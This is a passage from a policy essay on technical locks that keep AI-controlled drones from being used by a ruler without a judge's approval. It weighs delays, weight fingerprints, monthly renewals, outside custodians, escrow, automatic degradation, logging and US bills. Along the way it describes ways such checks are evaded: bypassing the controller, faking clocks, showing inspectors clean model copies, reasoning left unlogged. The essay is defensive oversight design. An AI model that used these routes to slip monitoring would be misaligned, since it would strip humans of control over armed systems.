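Who can see a technical change depends on the system. Anyone could read Ethereum's ledger and watch the fork happen. In Britain, the technical change was public from the first day because a feature vanished from people's settings, but the legal order behind it was secret. In a military system, both the legal decision and the technical change are more likely to be secret. Government lawyers can write a classified opinion that the second key is unnecessary, and engineers can then install a classified update.

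A working lock's clearest advantage over a statute is that it stops a president from launching a strike even if officers, judges and legislators all hesitate. This matters most on the first night, when people know least and have had no time to organise. Over several years, it probably matters more whether new equipment also gets the lock, because the government will replace most of the old equipment and the lock will survive only where someone insists on it. A statute requiring the lock in every new weapon would address that weakness. It would also make secret removal a crime, so an engineer ordered to remove the lock would have a legal reason to refuse.

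These rankings assume a president who owns the system. If a foreign supplier or a legislature controls the updates, a lock can last longer than the law that required it. As a small example, British users who already had Advanced Data Protection have so far kept their encryption despite the order against it.

### Why there is no failure rate yet

In the main recent count, rulers evaded term limits in about 17% of 234 expired terms. Nobody can give a comparable figure for technical limits on force, partly because there are so few cases. The United States has put locks on thousands of nuclear weapons, but these aren't independent trials, because one command's decision could affect all of them. The public record offers perhaps five systems that are separate enough to count, and even that number is generous. If all five had survived, that would be very weak evidence, because a failure rate of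 45% would still produce five survivals in a row about one time in 20. For term limits, the larger number of cases narrows the range to roughly 12% to 22%, allowing for random error alone.

Secrecy makes even those few cases unreliable. The dispute about the Minuteman codes became public because a former launch officer kept asking about them for decades. Without him, the missiles might be counted today as a case where the lock held from the start. Governments also have reasons to hide successes, since reporting that a lock stopped an unauthorized launch would reveal that someone had attempted one. The known cases could therefore overstate or understate how often locks hold, and nobody knows which error is larger.

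Most of these locks were also never meant to restrain a ruler. American presidents have kept permissive action links (PALs) for more than 60 years because the locks protect the president's control of nuclear weapons. In the removal model, the gain B from removing them is negative, so their survival is little evidence that rulers would keep limits on themselves. The Thor missiles in Britain come closer to a real test, but they left service after a few years, and neither government had tried to get around the other's key.

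Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. It is easy to tell whether a president left office on the date in the constitution, but the technical cases are less clear. Ethereum kept its general rule and made one exception. Apple's encryption is no longer available to new users in one country but continues for everyone else. The civilian failure rate would be 100% if both cases counted as failures and zero if neither did. Two famous cases can't settle the rate anyway, since they became famous because the limit ran into trouble.

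Researchers can tell when a president was tempted to break a term limit because the last permitted term has a known end date, but a drone lock has no such date. To calculate a comparable rate, they would need a list of the occasions when a ruler wanted to use force and a lock blocked her, and only the ruler and her closest staff could compile that list.

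## Ways to make removal slow, visible or costly

Nobody can look up how often locks on force fail, but a designer can still choose which part of the removal model to change. In that model, the president keeps the judge's key as long as her gain from removing it, B, is no more than the direct cost of removal, C, plus the expected punishment, qL. There are at least five ways to shift that balance, and all of them work better together than alone.

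### A compulsory delay

Engineers could build the drones' controller to wait 90 days before accepting any change to the two-key rule. A clock inside a sealed chip starts when the new code arrives, and nobody, including the president, has a command to shorten the wait. The delay reduces B, because unlocked drones are worth much less to the president once the crisis is over. It doesn't change C or L.

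The rest of the software needs faster repairs. If an enemy found a flaw that let it steer the drones, waiting 90 days to fix it could be disastrous. Designers would therefore have to keep the lock's code small and separate, and delay changes only to that code. The president's engineers might then bypass the lock, for example by changing the drone so that the command to fire no longer passes through the controller.

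A delay on removing a limit fails if the ruler can remove the delay first, as El Salvador's Assembly did before it abolished the presidential term limit. Engineers with access to the hardware can also try to speed up the clock that times the delay. If the controller gets the date from outside, it will accept any date they supply. The clock therefore has to be inside a sealed chip, and someone who doesn't work for the ruler has to inspect the seal.

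### Evidence of tampering

If the president can remove the lock secretly, q may be as low as 0.1. To make secret changes to an AI model detectable, Forethought recommends that the developer compute a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Several people store the string in different places and regularly recompute it from the model in use. If these checks raised q from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 3 to 7, although the lock would be no stronger.

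A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the model since the developer took the fingerprint. A hidden exception present from the start would pass every check. Inspectors also have to compute the fingerprint from the model the drones actually run, not from a clean copy the engineers hand them. And if engineers update the fleet 50 times a year for ordinary reasons, the fingerprint changes each time, and someone has to read every update to see whether it removes the limit.

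The main failure comes after detection, when the alarm doesn't reach anyone who can act on it. Patell and Guest point to gaps in what Congress learns about secret American programs. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting on some of the most sensitive ones, and then only two senior members and two staff on each relevant committee hear about them. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding the waiver for weapons derived from AI and setting fixed deadlines for notice. Even then, a senator who learns in a classified briefing that the judge's key is gone may not be free to tell anyone who could help.

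### Lapse by default

Suppose a court, a legislative committee and an inspectorate each have a 30% chance of standing up to the president, independently of one another. If all three must act together to punish her, the chance that they do is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose the drones stop working unless all three sign a renewal every month. One refusal is enough to stop the drones, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Each body is as likely to resist as before, but q is much higher because the president now needs all three to agree. William III similarly needed Parliament to renew the Mutiny Acts.

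A license renewed monthly, however, is a better check on a long campaign of repression than on a sudden coup. If the three bodies sign on the first of the month, the president can attack on the second and still have about four weeks of working drones. Daily renewal would leave her less time but make an accidental grounding more likely. If one renewal in 1,000 fails because of a lost message or a broken server, a monthly system has about a 1% chance of grounding the fleet by mistake in a given year, and a daily one has about a 31% chance.

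Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body disarm the country over an unrelated dispute. Requiring only two prevents this, but lowers the chance of stopping the president from 66% to 22%.

Forethought wants any plan for a government-led AI project to include sunset clauses, which make an arrangement expire on a set date. It expects governments to design such a project during a crisis, when they will probably use whatever plan is already written, so it wants someone to write a careful one beforehand.

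### Custody outside the ruler's command

If the president's own engineers keep the seal, the fingerprint and the renewal key, she can get them with an order. If a custodian who doesn't work for her keeps them, she has to persuade, rob or replace the custodian, which raises C. A custodian who refuses can also warn others, which raises q. If the estimates for the Soviet warheads in Ukraine were roughly right, a code held elsewhere can delay even a skilled owner for months.

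A domestic custodian of the key, such as a court or the legislature's own technical office, is easy to hold accountable but also easy for soldiers to raid. Keeping the key abroad protects it from such a raid but gives a foreign government power over the country's defenses. That government might withhold the key during a trade dispute or give it to the president in return for a favor.

One compromise is to split the signing key between a domestic court and a foreign custodian, so that changing the technical limit requires both and bribing one would not be enough. But this also makes honest changes harder, and the foreign custodian could block improvements for its own reasons.

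### Assets in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest discuss escrow as a way to reassure foreign rivals, but they call the idea speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they aren't sure it should.

Escrow raises L, and the penalty is easier to collect than most because the holder already has the assets. Suppose the president deposits something worth 10 to her, and the holder has an 80% chance of noticing a breach and keeping the deposit. Her expected loss from a breach rises by 8, so the threshold goes from 7 to 15.

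It is hard to decide when to return the deposit. If the contract sets a date, the person who made the promise can keep it until then and break it the next day. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to deposit something the state can use while someone else holds it. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and run its models on them remotely. The host would never have to return the chips, and could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit a fixed time after the United States reaches some level of AI capability. This would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

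A small deposit won't deter an aggressive government, and a legislature is unlikely to approve a very large one. A fixed deposit would also deter less as AI makes the country richer, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

An aggressive state might also take its deposit back by force. The holder can make this harder by destroying the assets as soon as it sees a breach, because the state would then have to attack its rival and the holder at the same time.

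Another weakness of escrow used at home is that much of the penalty falls on other people, as it did with Argentina's fixed exchange rate. The chips and artifacts belong to the country, and a president who expects to rule for life may be willing to lose them. The deposit has to include something she needs to stay in power, such as the computers her government runs on.

The holder must also be able to tell that a breach has happened, and the wording of a limit can prevent this. Patell and Guest give the example of a 2014 war powers bill, which defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might not meet this definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

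### Automatic degradation

Automatic degradation needs no holder. If sensors detect a forbidden attack, the state's own assets lock or break without anyone having to decide to punish the state. Patell and Guest's toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centers. For the drones, firing without the judge's key might lock the whole fleet for 60 days. This raises L, and it also raises q because no official needs the courage to act.

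The nearest precedent they offer is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. Russia and China rejected the result, though, so even an automatic penalty depended partly on whether other governments would apply it.

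False alarms are the greatest danger, since an enemy that can fake a violation can disarm the country. Patell and Guest compare this with an active shield, a weapon that fires only in response to an attack. An enemy has to hide an attack to defeat the shield, perhaps by jamming a signal, but has to fake an attack to set off degradation. Forging an authenticated message is probably harder than jamming one, but some physical sensors, such as those that detect radar or tremors, may be easier to set off falsely than to silence. A manual override would help after a false alarm, but the ruler could also use it after a real violation.

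Degradation also affects only the systems that designers connect to its trigger. A state could, at some expense, train a new AI system without the trigger. Patell and Guest suggest, even more speculatively, that trying to build such a system could itself set off the penalty.

### A 90-day delay against a 30-day crisis

Suppose unlocked drones would be worth 20 to the president during a 30-day uprising. Once the uprising has succeeded or collapsed, they would be worth nothing. As before, C is 2 and L is 10. Her chance of being punished is 0.1 if she can change the lock secretly and 0.9 if she has to announce the change.

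| Rules for changing the lock | What removal is worth once the uprising starts | When removing it in advance pays |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, no notice | 20 − 2 − 1 = 17 | She has no need to |
| No delay, public notice | 20 − 2 − 9 = 9 | She has no need to |
| 90-day delay, no notice | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | If an uprising is more than 15% likely |
| 90-day delay, public notice | 0 − 2 − 9 = −11 | If an uprising is more than 55% likely |

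Public notice alone doesn't protect the lock, because a gain of 20 outweighs even a near-certain punishment. The delay does, since the update would take effect 60 days too late, but a president who expects trouble can start the update early. If the process is secret, her expected loss from starting early is 3, so a 15% chance of gaining 20 is enough to justify it. Public notice raises the expected loss to 11, and she then needs a 55% chance. The notice therefore makes up for much of the delay's weakness against a president who plans ahead.

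These figures are based on the assumption that she keeps the gain even if she is punished. If her opponents use the 90 days to block the update, she has a 10% chance of getting anything. Removing the limit early then gains her at most 2 and loses her 11, so she is always worse off.

A crisis with a known date is more dangerous. If a president thinks there is a 70% chance that she will lose an election and want to cling to power, removing the lock in advance is worth 14 − 11 = 3, and she can file the notice early enough. A designer could prevent this by barring any change from taking effect between six months before an election and the winner's inauguration. The delay would also have to apply to new drones, or she could buy 400 unlocked ones within the 30 days instead of waiting to unlock the old ones.

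### Logs, approvals and command limits in the United States

Forethought thinks safeguards are worth having even if a leader could remove them, because many people who might seize power may be opportunists who might never try without easy access to AI systems that could help them. It also argues that everyone, even a powerful leader, has reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to take over. The point about opportunists fits the removal model, where a modest threshold is enough in most years. The argument from uncertainty is weaker for a president who already commands the drones, and is mainly a reason to adopt safeguards early.

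Forethought's proposals for the United States aim to compensate for the loss of officials and soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order. It wants the government to log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Human overseers may be too slow to follow what AI systems do, but the systems create records automatically, and other AI systems can search them. Software would report suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance. Forethought also wants to let national security whistleblowers talk freely to Congress and to make it easier for Congress's audit office to inspect secret uses of AI.

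Logging raises the chance that a ruler is caught and punished, mostly for slow abuses such as spying on opponents for months. It helps little after a successful coup, because the new ruler won't allow a trial where the logs could be used as evidence. Logs are also less informative if an AI model can do the important part of its reasoning without writing it down.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares record-keeping bills that several senators proposed that year. Mark Kelly's bill would make the military keep records of targeting decisions, and Adam Schiff's would require a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or type of engagement. Just Security objects that the bills give little guidance on what information investigators would need to reconstruct a decision made with AI.

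Forethought lists multi-party authorization among the rules that could make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opponents. Congress has considered weaker versions. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior defense officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance, and would require notice to Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House bill would leave the final decision to use lethal force with a human. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". But defense officials and commanders all answer to the president, so their approval can't replace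 a judge's.

Forethought would also limit how much autonomous force any one person can command. If the limit is 20 drones, as in the earlier example, a president who needs 400 to hold the capital has to recruit 20 officers. If each one she approaches has a 5% chance of reporting her, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If better drones let her hold the capital with 100, she needs only five officers, and the chance falls to 23%. Somebody therefore has to keep tightening the limit as the weapons improve.

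Forethought favors the defense bill as a legislative vehicle because Congress has to pass one every year. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with a Senate committee's text. The House version defers more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to update its own directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's report on the House committee's draft. On June 5, President Trump had already ordered the department to rewrite that directive. Forethought also expected more oversight if the president's opponents won Congress, and Democrats won both houses in November.

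### When the limit is wrong

All of these designs could hurt a country that is really under attack. An invader might kill the judge, cut the link to a foreign custodian or strike on the day a license runs out. The federal appeals court that ruled against Anthropic similarly feared that AI models might shut down in the middle of an operation. Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy is pointless if the democracy loses to a foreign rival. It prefers safeguards that barely reduce military capability, partly because one that weakens the military more gives a power-seeking leader a good excuse to remove it.

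The usual reply is to add an emergency exception that is narrow, brief and public. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, with a fairly narrow exception. The defense secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the secretary would have to sign the waiver personally and send Congress an unclassified notice within five days, though a classified annex could hold key details. The Senate committee's defense bill contains a similar ban with no waiver. Just Security considers that version stronger, and on paper it is, but a president with no lawful way around the ban in a real emergency may ask her lawyers to reinterpret it, and their reading could outlast the emergency.

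Slotkin's exit would not stop a coup, because the president can dismiss a secretary who won't sign, and five days is long enough to carry one out. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours. Even an exit that closed automatically after a day would have been open long enough for him, so a time limit protects people only against what a ruler does after it expires. Restricting what the exit allows matters more. An exit that unlocked the drones only near the border would be of little use against a parliament in a capital far from the border. But the drones would also be of little use against invaders who had reached the capital, so human soldiers would have to fight them there.

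A ruler may also corrupt or replace the people who hold the veto. The president could bribe the judge, threaten her family or wait for her to retire and appoint a friend. Spreading the veto among five judges, any three of whom can approve a strike, makes this harder. It also means the others can still approve a strike if an invader kills one or two of them. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of giving in to the president, the chance that at least three do is about 16%. But if the president can frighten all five with the same threat, the chance goes back to 30%, and a party that appoints all five may not need to threaten anyone. Choosing the judges at random from a large pool for each decision would make them harder to corrupt in advance, but it takes time, and it doesn't help once a ruler has packed the whole judiciary.

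A limit that nobody can remove, however, may preserve a bad rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people in all areas could be used to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors want something else, but AI systems could go on enforcing the same rule. Patell and Guest's warning about permanent guarantees applies here too, because "obey the president's family" would be as permanent as "No strike without the judge's key".

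A designer can avoid this by making the rule slow to change instead of unchangeable, for example by requiring a long delay, a public vote and an election in between. That gives up the certainty of a foreclosure guarantee, because a patient and popular ruler can get through any procedure that a patient and popular reformer can, and the machine cannot tell them apart. Making the rule expire unless a later generation renews it has a similar drawback, because a ruler can wait for the expiry date just as she could wait for the release of a deposit held in escrow.
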